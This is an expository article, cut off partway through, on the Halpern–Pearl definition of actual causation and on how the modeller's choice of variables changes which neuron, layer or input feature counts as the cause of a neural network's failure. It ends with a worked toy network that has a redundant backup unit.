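# How the choice of variables and level of description decides what counts as the cause of a neural network's failure

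## The Halpern–Pearl test for an actual cause

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. "David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year" is a claim of actual causation. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about types of event, and it can be true even though many smokers never get the disease. Halpern (2015) gives both examples in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* and says that scientists mostly want claims about types. Courts and accident investigators want claims about particular events, usually after the fact, because such claims bear on who was responsible and who should pay, as Hitchcock (2021) points out in *Pearl on Actual Causation*.

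The same kind of question comes up when a neural network fails. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that are adjusted by training on examples. Suppose a language model, a neural network that continues text, gives the wrong date of birth for an obscure person when it could have output "I don't know". People who want to prevent more confident false answers ask what caused this one. The candidates include a single neuron, a whole layer, a learned concept and a standing tendency to guess.

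The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised an influential formal definition of an actual cause. The definition applies only relative to a causal model, so whether something counts as a cause can depend on which variables the modeler chose.

### Causal models and the forest fire

A causal model is a list of variables with their possible values, plus equations that show how each variable depends on the others. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives the example of a forest fire. Lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a lit match, and the forest burns down. The model has three variables, each with the values 0 and 1: *L* (lightning strikes), *M* (the arsonist drops a match) and *F* (the forest burns).

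These three variables are endogenous, meaning that the model explains their values and one can intervene on them. Exogenous variables stand for whatever the modeller takes as given. Here a single exogenous variable covers the weather and the arsonist's motives. Its value is a pair (*i*, *j*), and the model contains the equations *L* = *i* and *M* = *j*. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. In this story the context is (1, 1), so the lightning and the match both occur. Only endogenous variables can be causes under the definition, so nothing the modeller puts into the context can count as a cause.

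The equation for *F* depends on whether one source of fire is enough to burn the forest. If either is enough, *F* = max(*L*, *M*), and the scenario is disjunctive. If both are needed, *F* = min(*L*, *M*), and the scenario is conjunctive.

The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language, from right to left only, so if the forest catches fire in some other way, *L* and *M* keep their values. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all other equations as they are. In the disjunctive scenario in context (1, 1), the intervention *M* ← 0 means that somebody stops the arsonist. The equation for *L* still gives 1, so *F* is still 1. Halpern and Pearl mostly restrict themselves to models without feedback loops. In these models, the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones, and solving the equations in that order gives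 each variable exactly one value in every context.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that defining actual causes with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the model's equations hold whatever happens on a given day. For example, *F* = max(*L*, *M*) is just as true on a day without lightning, match or fire. An actual cause depends on both the equations and what happened that day.

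### Where the but-for test fails

Under the but-for test used in law, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. In a causal model, the event *X* = *x* is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and setting *X* to some other value *x*′, with nothing else held fixed, would have prevented the outcome.

The but-for test works well in the conjunctive scenario. There is no fire without both the lightning and the match, so each is a but-for cause. In the disjunctive scenario, the match still burns the forest under *L* ← 0, and the lightning still burns it under *M* ← 0. Only the double intervention *L* ← 0, *M* ← 0 gives *F* = 0. So neither event passes the test, even though both are causes of the fire.

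Philosophers call this symmetric overdetermination. Hitchcock reports that most people judge both events in such a case to be causes, and he adds that an older repair, due to the philosopher David Lewis, is no help with it. Lewis let a cause reach its effect through a chain of but-for steps. One can insert a variable between the lightning and the fire, say a burning tree, but the forest would have burned without the burning tree too, so the chain breaks at its last link. (The but-for test also fails where one process beats another to the outcome, as when a stone shatters a bottle just before a second stone would have hit it.)

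### The three conditions

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but run it with some of the other variables held at chosen values. The candidate cause *X* = *x* may be one event or several joined by "and"; the outcome φ may be any combination of events. The candidate is an actual cause of φ, in a given model and context, if it meets three conditions:

- AC1. *X* = *x* and φ both happened.
- AC2. The counterfactual test: with certain other variables held at permitted values, changing *X* would have made φ false.
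- AC3. Minimality: no smaller part of *X* = *x* already meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause by requiring it to be minimal. If lighting a match passes AC2 as a cause of the fire, then so does lighting a match and sneezing. AC3 rules out the combination because lighting the match passes AC2 on its own.

All the difficulty sits in AC2, and Halpern and Pearl revised it more than once. Under the 2005 version, which Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, set out, one divides the endogenous variables into two groups. The group *Z* contains *X* and, roughly, the variables on the causal path from *X* to the outcome. The group *W* contains the rest. There must then be an alternative value *x*′ for *X*, and values *w* for the variables in *W*, such that:

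- (a) under *X* ← *x*′ and *W* ← *w*, φ is false;
- (b) with *X* at its actual value *x*, φ stays true whichever of the variables in *W* one sets to their values in *w*, and whichever of the variables in *Z* one puts back at their actual values.

Part (a) is the but-for test in altered circumstances, and the values in *w* need not be the actual ones. Part (b) limits this freedom so that the test does not attribute to *X* an effect that the alterations produced. An example from Mark Hopkins and Pearl shows why (b) has to cover every subset of *W*. A prisoner dies if *A* loads *B*'s gun and *B* shoots, or if *C* loads and shoots his own gun. In fact *A* loads, *B* does not shoot, and *C* does. If *B* is set to shoot and *C* is set not to, the prisoner's death depends on whether *A* loads. Without the subset requirement, *A*'s loading would therefore count as a cause of a death that *C* alone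 brought about. But (b) must also hold when only one of the two changes is made. If *C* is set not to shoot and *B* is left as he was, the prisoner lives even though *A* loaded the gun, so (b) fails and *A*'s loading is not a cause.

The modified version of 2015 allows any set *W* of endogenous variables to be held fixed, but only at their actual values. With *W* held fixed, there must be a value *x*′ such that φ is false under *X* ← *x*′. Part (b) is no longer needed, because returning *X* to its actual value restores what happened. The set *W*, its values and *x*′ together form a witness, the evidence that *X* = *x* is a cause.

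Under the 2005 version, the lightning (*L* = 1) is a cause of the disjunctive fire. AC1 holds because lightning and fire both happened, and AC3 holds because a single event has no smaller part. For AC2, take *W* = {*M*} with the non-actual value 0, and *x*′ = 0. With neither lightning nor match there is no fire, which gives (a). With lightning there is a fire whether or not the match drops, which gives (b). By the same argument, the match is also a cause. The two together are not a cause, because AC3 rules out a pair when either event passes alone.

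Under the modified version, *L* = 1 fails the test on its own. The match did drop, so we can freeze *M* only at 1, and the forest then burns whatever *L* is. Leaving *M* unfrozen makes no difference, because its own equation also gives 1. Freezing *F* at 1 just guarantees the fire. So *L* = 1 has no witness, and neither does *M* = 1. The pair has one, because setting both *L* and *M* to 0, with nothing frozen, prevents the fire. Neither passes alone, so AC3 holds too, and Halpern concludes that the cause is the conjunction of lightning and match, each of which is only "part of a cause".

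| Context (1, 1) | But-for test | 2005 version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either source suffices, *F* = max(*L*, *M*) | no cause | lightning; match | lightning and match together |
| Both needed, *F* = min(*L*, *M*) | lightning; match | lightning; match | lightning; match |

The versions agree in the bottom row because, as Halpern proves, a single event that is a but-for cause is a cause under every version of the definition. In the top row, he sees merit in both answers. Calling the lightning a cause outright is arguably right, but the modified version arguably has the advantage of separating the two scenarios, which the 2005 version does not. Much of this difference is wording, since both versions give the same answer here if "part of a cause" is read as "cause".

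That translation does not always work. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under the 2005 version, but the converse fails, as Brad Weslake's lamp example shows. Three switches *A*, *B* and *C* can each stand at −1, 0 or 1, and the lamp is on if at least two of them agree. In the actual case, *A* = 1 and *B* = *C* = −1, so the lamp is on. Intuitively, *A*'s position did not light it. But the 2005 version allows *B* to be set to 1 while *C* stays at −1. The lamp is then on with *A* = 1 and off with *A* = 0, so *A* = 1 counts as a cause. The modified version forbids that setting, so *A* = 1 is not even part of a cause. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is right, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

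### A trained network as a causal model

Some vocabulary first. A neuron is a unit that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function; the resulting number is its activation. A layer is one stage of the computation, taking its input from earlier stages. Most language models are transformers, and each of their layers has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. An MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron") contains the neurons and works on each position separately. The residual stream is the running sum of vectors that the layers read from and add to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer *k*, leaving out a rescaling operation, as

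hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁) + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where h′ₖ is the stream after the attention step. Adding up the steps, the stream at any depth equals the encoded input plus everything that heads and MLP blocks have written so far.

This is already a set of structural equations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, spells out the translation for a small network with input *X*, two hidden layers *H*₁ = f₁(*X*) and *H*₂ = f₂(*H*₁), and output *Y* = f₃(*H*₂). The input is the exogenous variable, so a context is one particular input. The hidden activations and the output are endogenous. Nothing in the network is random once the input is fixed. (Where a language model picks its next word by lot, the draw can go in as a further exogenous variable.)

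Ablation replaces a unit's activation by zero, by an average or by its value on another input, to see what changes. In causal terms it is an intervention. Researchers often call the variant with another input's value activation patching, and it works, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes, on whole layers, attention heads or individual neurons. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) gives the measured effect of forcing an internal object *o* to the value *õ* as

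Δ*F*(*o*) = *F*(do(*o* ← *õ*)) − *F*(*o*)

with *F* now standing for some output of interest, such as the probability of a given word, and "do" marking the intervention.

The equation *F* = max(*L*, *M*) for a real forest is an empirical claim, which would be false if the wood were too damp for a match to light. For a neural network, the computation graph, which records which operation feeds which, gives the equations exactly, and anyone who has the weights can carry out any intervention on it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask readers to imagine a brain science with free access to every neural signal and unlimited power to change it. They observe that researchers on artificial networks are in that position, limited only by computing resources. Outsiders who can use a commercial model only through its public interface lack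 this access. Two people who have it may disagree about what caused a confident false answer, but they can usually run the network to settle what it would have output with a given neuron at zero.

Trained networks remain difficult cases because they often resemble the disjunctive forest. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), they commonly contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so ablating one can leave the output unchanged because another compensates. An engineer who rules out a pathway because ablating it changed nothing makes the same mistake as an investigator who rules out the lightning because the match would have burned the forest anyway. If ablating one unit on one prompt removes the failure, that unit's activation was a but-for cause, and hence an actual cause under both versions of the test, provided that the replacement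 value is one the causal model allows for that variable. If ablating it changes nothing, that shows only that setting the unit to this value, with everything else running free, does not prevent the failure. Another value might, or the same value with a second unit held fixed.

Searching through those possibilities takes a lot of computation. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies the modified version to single predictions, taking as variables the features of the input rather than the units inside the network. In its running example, a bank's network rates a loan applicant as high risk, and the variables include high income, high expenses and having a guarantor, some of which influence others. In 68.7% of the test cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. The paper's algorithm found every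 minimal cause in models with up to 28 variables, within 180 seconds per case, where there were as many as 2.3 × 10¹³ pairs of candidate cause and frozen set. Each additional variable doubles the number of sets that could be frozen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models with a few billion parameters, counts between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes per model at the level of neurons. An exhaustive search is infeasible at that size, which is a practical reason to prefer coarser variables.

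### One occasion or many

The Halpern–Pearl definition applies to one event in one context, whereas most experiments on networks measure an average change over a set of prompts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using Pearl's ranking of causal questions. Ablation and patching test whether changing *A* changes *B*, which is a question about interventions. Whether changing *A* would have changed *B* for a particular input is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires stronger evidence.

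Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims about a single prompt largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for raw activations, because the computation is deterministic and one can rerun the same prompt with only one activation changed. They accept in their own worked example that a change which turns harmful compliance into refusal on a given prompt would have caused refusal on that run. Their warning applies more strongly to claims about a concept, because it is unclear whether the altered numbers represent only that concept.

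In the forest example, lightning's average effect does not determine whether it was an actual cause on a particular day. Suppose the disjunctive equation holds and a match drops on half of all days. Forcing lightning on rather than off changes the outcome only on days without a match, so its average effect is one half. On the day of the story, its effect is zero because a match also dropped, yet lightning was a cause under the 2005 version and part of one under the modified version. On a day with a match and no lightning, lightning was not a cause, although its average effect is still one half.

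*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses such averages. In one task, the network must give the opposite of a word after seeing example pairs such as hot and cold. The experimenters scramble the examples, insert into one attention head its mean activation from unscrambled prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. This gives the effect for one prompt, though the inserted value is already a mean over many prompts. They then average the effects over all prompts and datasets. Asiaee argues more generally that every such score is an expectation over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions, and that changing either one changes the claim. For example, a simplified model of a network might match the original when each internal coordinate is swapped with probability 0.1 but match it much less well at 0.5.

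Averaging matters most when different prompts trigger different mechanisms, and recent work suggests that they often do. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) extracts a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in the language model GPT-2 small. The circuits fall into two groups according to the sentence template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost none between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in a task where the network must work out who received something, with circuits grouped by the order of the names in the prompt. A circuit averaged over different groups of prompts might not describe what the network did on any single prompt.

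*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* handles the variation by extracting a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and defining the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a chosen share of them. This is a sensible way to find what a network usually relies on, but it drops components that are decisive on only a few prompts, and an unusual failure may well be among those prompts. Barez and colleagues distinguish such circuits for a whole capability from query-level circuits, which trace how the network reached its output on a single input. Query-level circuits are much closer to what an investigation of one confident false answer needs. AC2 must still be checked, though, because tracing how much each unit contributed to an output does not show whether the output would have been different without that unit.

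## What a causal model leaves to the modeller

The three conditions apply to a causal model that someone has already written down. Once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world fixes the equations among them, and anyone able to intervene can check them. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore call the equations objective but the choice of variables subjective, and they accept that this makes judgements of actual causation partly subjective too.

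### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both have perfect aim. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's arrives. Most people say Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. The but-for test doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle even if Suzy hadn't thrown.

The obvious model has three endogenous variables, each with the values 0 and 1: *ST* (Suzy throws), *BT* (Billy throws) and *BS* (the bottle shatters). Its equation is

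*BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*)

This model has the same structure as the disjunctive forest fire, so the results are the same. Each throw is a cause under the 2005 version, while under the modified version only the two throws together are a cause. The throws are interchangeable in the equation, so no definition applied to this model alone could favour Suzy's.

Now add two variables, *SH* (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and *BH* (Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact):

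*SH* = *ST*
*BH* = min(*BT*, 1 − *SH*)
*BS* = max(*SH*, *BH*)

Both children throw, so *SH* = 1, *BH* = 0 and *BS* = 1.

The modified version is quicker to check. If *BH* is frozen at its actual value 0 and *ST* is set to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If *BT* is set to 0, the bottle still shatters whichever other variables are frozen at their actual values, because Suzy's rock still hits. Billy's throw is not even part of a cause, because any change that saves the bottle has to stop Suzy's rock, and stopping Suzy's rock passes the test without changing Billy's throw.

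Under the 2005 version, the witness for Suzy sets *BT* to 0. With no throws the bottle survives, and with Suzy's throw it shatters whether or not Billy throws, so both parts of AC2 hold. The corresponding witness for Billy sets *ST* to 0. Part (a) holds because the bottle then shatters only if Billy throws. But part (b) must also hold when *BH* is restored to its actual value of 0, and then no rock hits the bottle, so it survives even though Billy threw. Other ways of dividing up the variables fail for the same reason, because part (a) always needs *SH* = 0 and the bottle survives when *SH* and *BH* are both 0.

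Neither model contains a false equation. Eliminating *SH* and *BH* from the larger one gives *BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*) again, so the larger model is a conservative extension of the smaller one, meaning that it adds variables but keeps every relation among the old ones. The smaller model cannot distinguish this story from one in which both rocks land together, where it would be reasonable to call both throws causes. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that anyone who wants to call only one of two rival events the cause needs a variable whose value depends on which event produced the outcome. In a shooting with two gunmen, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

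### Naming a gate

Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that extra variables change a verdict only when they change the layout of paths between the variables. Inserting a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire still leaves just two paths into *F*. Adding *SH* and *BH* opens a new path, from Suzy's throw through both hits to the bottle. They offer this as an intuition and leave the exact conditions to future research.

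Fault trees supply a test. A fault tree is a diagram with which engineers trace a system's failure back to failed components, through gates that need either one failed input or all of them. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, read such trees as causal models. Their example is a lock on the waterways of Utrecht with a "fish doorbell": members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring when they see fish, and the lock operator can watch the feed too. The lock fails to open (*LF*) if the electricity fails (*EF*), or if the public (*PF*) and the operator (*OF*) both fail to act:

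*LF* = max(*EF*, min(*PF*, *OF*))

If the power is out, the public missed the fish, and the operator was paying attention, then the public's lapse is a cause of the lock staying shut under the earliest version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. That version matches the 2005 one except that part (b) has to hold only when all of *W* is set to its chosen values, not for every subset of *W*. With *EF* set to 0 and *OF* set to 1, whether the lock opens depends on what the public does.

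Now give the inner gate a name, *AF* = min(*PF*, *OF*), for "the alert fails", so that *LF* = max(*EF*, *AF*). The logic is the same and no event has gained a new path to the lock, yet the public's lapse is no longer a cause. Because the operator was paying attention, *AF* was actually 0. Part (b) has to survive putting it back at 0, and with the power restored the lock then opens. (Placing *AF* in *W* does not help either, since the public then has no influence on the lock.)

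Halpern and Pearl had in effect already repaired this. Under their 2005 version, the public's lapse is not a cause in either model, because part (b) also covers the case in which one restores only the power, and in that case the attentive operator's alert opens the lock. But Caltais and colleagues construct two logically equivalent trees for which the 2005 version gives opposite results on the same event. In one tree, the system fails if *e*₁ occurs, or if *e*₁ and *e*₂ both occur, so *e*₂ makes no difference and is not a cause, although it is a cause in the other tree. Such cases are uncommon. The first tree has an "and" gate and an "or" gate on one path that share an input, and only 10 of the 54 real fault trees in a benchmark contain any such path.

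Under the modified version, naming gates never changes which failures of basic components count as causes. A set of component failures is a cause if repairing all of them would have prevented the system failure and repairing only some of them would not. Fault trees contain no negation, so repairing one component can never make another part fail, and freezing other variables at their actual values never helps to prevent the failure. Freezing does help with the rocks. Stopping Suzy makes Billy's rock hit, so her throw makes a difference only when *BH* is frozen at 0. Trained networks have negative weights as well as positive ones, so silencing one unit can raise another's activation, and this theorem does not apply to them.

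Caltais and colleagues consider the sensitivity to gates desirable, because a named gate stands for a real event that might happen without its usual inputs. This could happen, for instance, if the engineers overlooked one way an alert can fail.

### Values, overlaps and background

Modellers also choose which values each variable can take. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, soldiers always obey the highest-ranking officer who gives an order. A sergeant and a major both order them to march, and they march. If each officer's variable is 1 for "march" and 0 for "no order", the model cannot represent conflicting orders, so it cannot include the fact that the major's order would prevail. Halpern and Hitchcock add a third value for "some other order". The equation can then specify that the soldiers march if the major orders it and the sergeant orders something else, but not if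 the orders are reversed.

How many values a variable needs depends on what else is in the model. If a front door is stuck and opens only to a hard push, a variable with two values, hard push or not, is enough to explain whether it opens. If the model also includes a burglar alarm that any push sets off, the variable needs three values: hard push, ordinary push and no push.

Halpern and Hitchcock also forbid variables whose values are logically related. Suppose Martha says "hello" loudly. She could not have said it loudly without saying it, but saying it did not cause her to say it loudly. A model with a separate variable for each would allow an intervention in which she says "hello" loudly without saying it, which is meaningless. The opposite mistake is to combine independent events into one variable. Suppose a single variable replaces *SH* and *BH*, with the value 1 if Suzy's rock hits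 and 0 if Billy's does. The model can no longer represent the case in which neither rock hits, which is the only way to show that the shattering depended on Suzy's throw.

The Martha rule excludes causal models that allow logically impossible combinations of values. The state of a neural network's layer consists of the activations of its neurons. A model with one variable for the layer and others for its neurons would break the rule, because it would let someone set the layer to one state and the neurons to another. An investigator who wonders whether a neuron or its whole layer caused a confident false answer therefore needs a separate model for each and has to compare the two.

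The modeller also decides what to treat as background. In the forest fire, the oxygen in the air and the dryness of the wood are exogenous, so neither can be a cause. If oxygen had its own endogenous variable, it would be a but-for cause, because nothing burns without it. Lawyers resist calling oxygen a cause unless it was out of place, and Halpern and Hitchcock build a similar idea into the model. In one example, an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard has already put in an antidote, and the victim lives. If *A* stands for "no poison" and *B* for "antidote", then survival = max(*A*, *B*). This is the same equation as in the forest fire, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, though hardly anyone would call it one.

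When two cases have the same equations but different causes, something outside the equations must account for the difference. One proposal adds a normality ordering, which ranks possible states by how typical they are. A witness, the alternative state used to show that the effect depends on the cause, then counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Poisoned coffee is less normal than unpoisoned coffee, so the witness that would make the antidote a cause is excluded. Its proponents concede that a modeller can make any causal claim come out false by ranking the actual state as more normal than every possible witness.

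### Input features that depend on one another

Stories about rocks and coffee show that modelling choices can change a verdict, but not how often they do. Strobel and colleagues measured the effect of one such choice, whether to treat a network's input features as dependent on one another. Their causal model describes how the features influence each other, and a separate trained network, which stays fixed, takes the features as input. An intervention on one feature first spreads to the others through the causal model's equations, and the network then produces a new output.

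One applicant in the loan example has high income, high expenses, negative cash flow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network gives a risk score of 0.66, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as high risk. Setting high expenses to "no" lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause without any other variable being held fixed. Setting negative cash flow to "no" does not change the rating by itself, because for this applicant it also switches on unsecured exposure. If unsecured exposure is held at its actual value, the rating does change. The applicant therefore has two separate minimal causes, and a bank that reported only one would mislead.

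For the systematic test, they generated random causal models with between 6 and 34 yes-or-no features, trained networks on data from them, and searched for every minimal cause of individual outputs. The outcome to be explained was that the output, normalised to run from 0 to 1, lay within 0.3 of its actual value. They acknowledge that this margin is also a modelling choice. Of the 115 runs that finished in time, 13.0% had exactly one minimal cause, and 18.3% had none because no permitted change moved the output far enough. The rest, more than two thirds, had several.

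They then removed the equations linking the features and let each feature vary independently, as many explanation methods do. The search returned 59% more causes, which were 20% larger on average, but it recovered only a third of the true minimal causes. Of the causes it returned, 74.3% would have changed the output but included more features than necessary, presumably because changing one feature would also have changed some of the others.

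The case study concerns SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. The network flags households whose benefits may contain errors, and the causal model comes from the programme's eligibility regulation. Ignoring dependencies among the inputs raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the regulation-based model, which the method assumes is correct. The case study covers only eleven instances, and the random models need not resemble any real domain. Still, the results show that two people who agree about the network, the input and the definition of a cause can report very different lists of causes if they disagree about how the inputs depend on one another.

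### Which model should count?

Halpern and Hitchcock think that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but that a modeller can still choose badly. A lawyer who blames a crash on faulty brakes has to defend the model behind the claim, and the other side can attack it by showing that it gives wrong or misleading predictions about interventions. It would also count against the model if its verdict kept reversing as variables were added. They do not expect such considerations to single out one model, so a critic could object that two careful people might disagree about Billy with nothing left to settle the matter.

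In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, a two-part survey of the philosophical debate, McDonald finds this looseness easier to accept for causal explanation, which depends on what people want to know, than for causation itself, which many philosophers think does not. The reply is that subjectivity about actual causes need not make causation in general subjective, since the effects of interventions stay objective. This reply is strong for neural networks, because running the network settles what each intervention would do. People can still disagree about which of those facts to call causal.

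Other philosophers want a verdict that does not depend on any particular model. According to McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, the most common proposal is that one event caused another if the test succeeds in at least one apt model. An apt model must at least be accurate. The values of each variable must exclude one another and cover all the possibilities, and different variables must stand for distinct things. Ned Hall instead requires the test to succeed in every apt model.

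In the rock-throwing example, if a throw is a cause whenever one apt model counts it as one, the three-variable model makes Billy's throw a cause, unless something disqualifies that model. If every apt model must count it as one, Billy's throw is not a cause, but neither is Suzy's if even one apt model misses its role. McDonald therefore thinks that the choice between "some" and "every" matters less than it seems, because either way the result depends on which models count as apt.

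Requiring a causal model to be accurate does too little to narrow the choice of variables. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, describes Alice, a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory whose paint chips are all scarlet or cyan. Alice sees a scarlet chip and pecks. A model with the variable "red or not red" is accurate in that yard because every red chip there is scarlet. So there is an apt model in which the chip's being red caused the peck, although Alice would have ignored a crimson chip.

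Or suppose that the Prince of Wales promises to water the Queen's plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. If the greenhouse is open only during the twenty minutes when biscuits are on offer at the far end of the palace, he cannot do both. A variable with the values "eats biscuits" and "waters the plant" is then accurate, and in that model eating biscuits killed the plant. In both cases the model is accurate only because its maker holds certain background facts fixed. McDonald argues in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that causation holds only relative to a set of background possibilities. The chip's redness caused the peck relative to the factory yard, but not relative to all the colours a chip could have. Once the set is specified, what caused what does not depend on anyone's opinion. But somebody still has to specify the set, so part of the modeller's freedom moves from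 choosing the variables to choosing the background.

Gallow, in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, addresses this variation with a theory on which removing an inessential variable from a model never changes a verdict. As McDonald reports the rule, a variable is inessential if it lies entirely between its neighbours, as the brush fire does between the lightning and the forest fire, and essential if the neighbour on one side also affects the neighbour on the other side directly. *SH* can be removed because Suzy's throw affects everything else only through it, but *BH* must stay because Suzy's hit affects the bottle both directly and through *BH*. The three-variable model therefore omits an essential variable, and its verdict on Billy does not count. The alert gate in the doorbell example is inessential by the same rule, so the earliest Halpern–Pearl definition does not meet Gallow's requirement.

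Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, call the theory the strongest competitor to their own account, although they think theirs fits our causal judgements better. McDonald doubts that variation between models is a problem for anyone who requires only one apt model, since that requirement already allows for disagreement among models. Hall's defence is that merely enriching a model should not disrupt the causal relations it already captured.

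Transformers make the rule hard to apply in practice. The residual stream runs both through and past each neuron and attention head. Each component therefore lies on one route between two stages of the stream while a direct route also connects them, which is the pattern that makes *BH* indispensable. Read strictly, the rule would disqualify every model coarser than the full network. McDonald's *Essential Structure for Causal Models* defends an even stricter principle, that an apt model must include every variable that would occupy this position if someone introduced it. A defender can fairly answer that the rule concerns which model is right, not which is convenient, but an investigator who follows it still has hundreds of thousands of variables and no feasible way to search them.

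The purpose of the inquiry might decide instead. Asked what caused a serious road accident, a traffic engineer might name the bad road design, an educator poor driver training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Halpern and Hitchcock give this example and find every answer reasonable. The algorithm of Strobel and colleagues allows this kind of choice by letting its user list the variables that may appear in a cause. The user might leave out administrative variables, for instance, but the algorithm can still freeze them.

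Choosing a model by its purpose works well here because the four answers do not conflict. One large model could contain the road, the training, the pub and the break-up, and all four could be causes in it. But purpose cannot settle whether Billy's throw was a cause. A lawyer defending Suzy would want the three-variable model because it spreads the blame, but that would not justify leaving out whose rock hit. A developer who can retrain a language model and one who can only edit its activations may reasonably look for different causes of a confident false answer. If their models contradict each other about the same unit, though, they cannot use their purposes to decide who is right.

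James Woodward's paper "The Problem of Variable Choice" (2016) looks for general criteria for choosing variables. McDonald credits Woodward with the requirement that any variable can take any of its values whatever values the others take. This rules out Martha's two variables, and it rules out including a layer and its own neurons in the same model. Woodward also wants a variable's values to cover all the serious alternatives and no others. On this view, the Queen's failure to water a stranger's plants did not kill them, because her watering them was never a serious possibility. For a network, one would have to ask whether zero activation is a serious possibility for a neuron that is never silent in normal use. McDonald points out that if people decide what counts as serious, they also help to decide what counts as a cause.

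The survey covers two more criteria: adding or removing variables should not reverse a causal verdict, and a cause should include no more detail than its effect requires. McDonald, citing Woodward, allows that such criteria may be only rules of thumb that can be set aside in a particular case. A model of a network's neurons and a model of its layers can each satisfy Woodward's conditions, as long as nobody combines them.

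## One small network, one failure, five causal models

A toy network, small enough to solve by hand, shows how far a verdict can move while the network, the input and the failure all stay the same. The only input is *U*, which is 1 if the prompt contains a certain trigger and 0 if not. Two neurons copy it, and a backup unit *B* switches on only when the trigger is present and both neurons are at 0:

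*h*₁ = *U*
*h*₂ = *U*
*B* = 1 if *U* = 1 and *h*₁ = *h*₂ = 0; otherwise *B* = 0
*F* = 1 if *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *B* ≥ 1; otherwise *F* = 0

*F* = 1 is the failure. *U* could mean "the question concerns an obscure person" and *F* a confident false answer, but the analysis below doesn't depend on this interpretation. In the case considered here, the trigger is present, so both neurons are at 1, the backup is at 0 and the network fails.

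| Intervention | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *B* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *h*₁ ← 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *h*₂ ← 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *h*₁ ← 0, *h*₂ ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₁ ← 0, *h*₂ ← 0, *B* ← 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the neurons one at a time or together does not stop the failure. It stops only when the backup is also held at 0, as in the last row. This kind of redundancy is also common in trained networks.

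Standard circuit tests don't distinguish the two neurons, which produced the failure in this run, from the backup unit, which did nothing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when every connection outside the circuit carries activations from a reference run, here a run with *U* = 0. The two neurons are sufficient but not necessary. So is the backup unit, because it switches on and produces the failure alone when the neurons' connections carry zeros. The Halpern–Pearl definition can distinguish the neurons from the backup if the causal model has the right variables.

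### Five sets of variables

The derivations here use the modified version, with *U* exogenous and equal to 1. (In every model *F* = 1 also counts as a cause of itself, which is of no interest.)

In the neuron model, the endogenous variables are *h*₁, *h*₂, *B* and *F*. Setting *h*₁ to 0 leaves *h*₂ at 1, whether *h*₂ is frozen or follows its equation, so the network still fails. The same holds with the neurons swapped, so neither is a cause by itself. Setting both to 0 switches *B* on if *B* follows its equation. But *B* was actually 0, so we may freeze it at 0, and then the total and *F* are both 0. The pair *h*₁ = 1, *h*₂ = 1 is therefore a cause, and each neuron is part of a cause. No other set qualifies. *B* = 0 alone isn't a cause because switching the backup on doesn't prevent the failure, and any set that lacks one of the neurons leaves that neuron on, so the network still fails.

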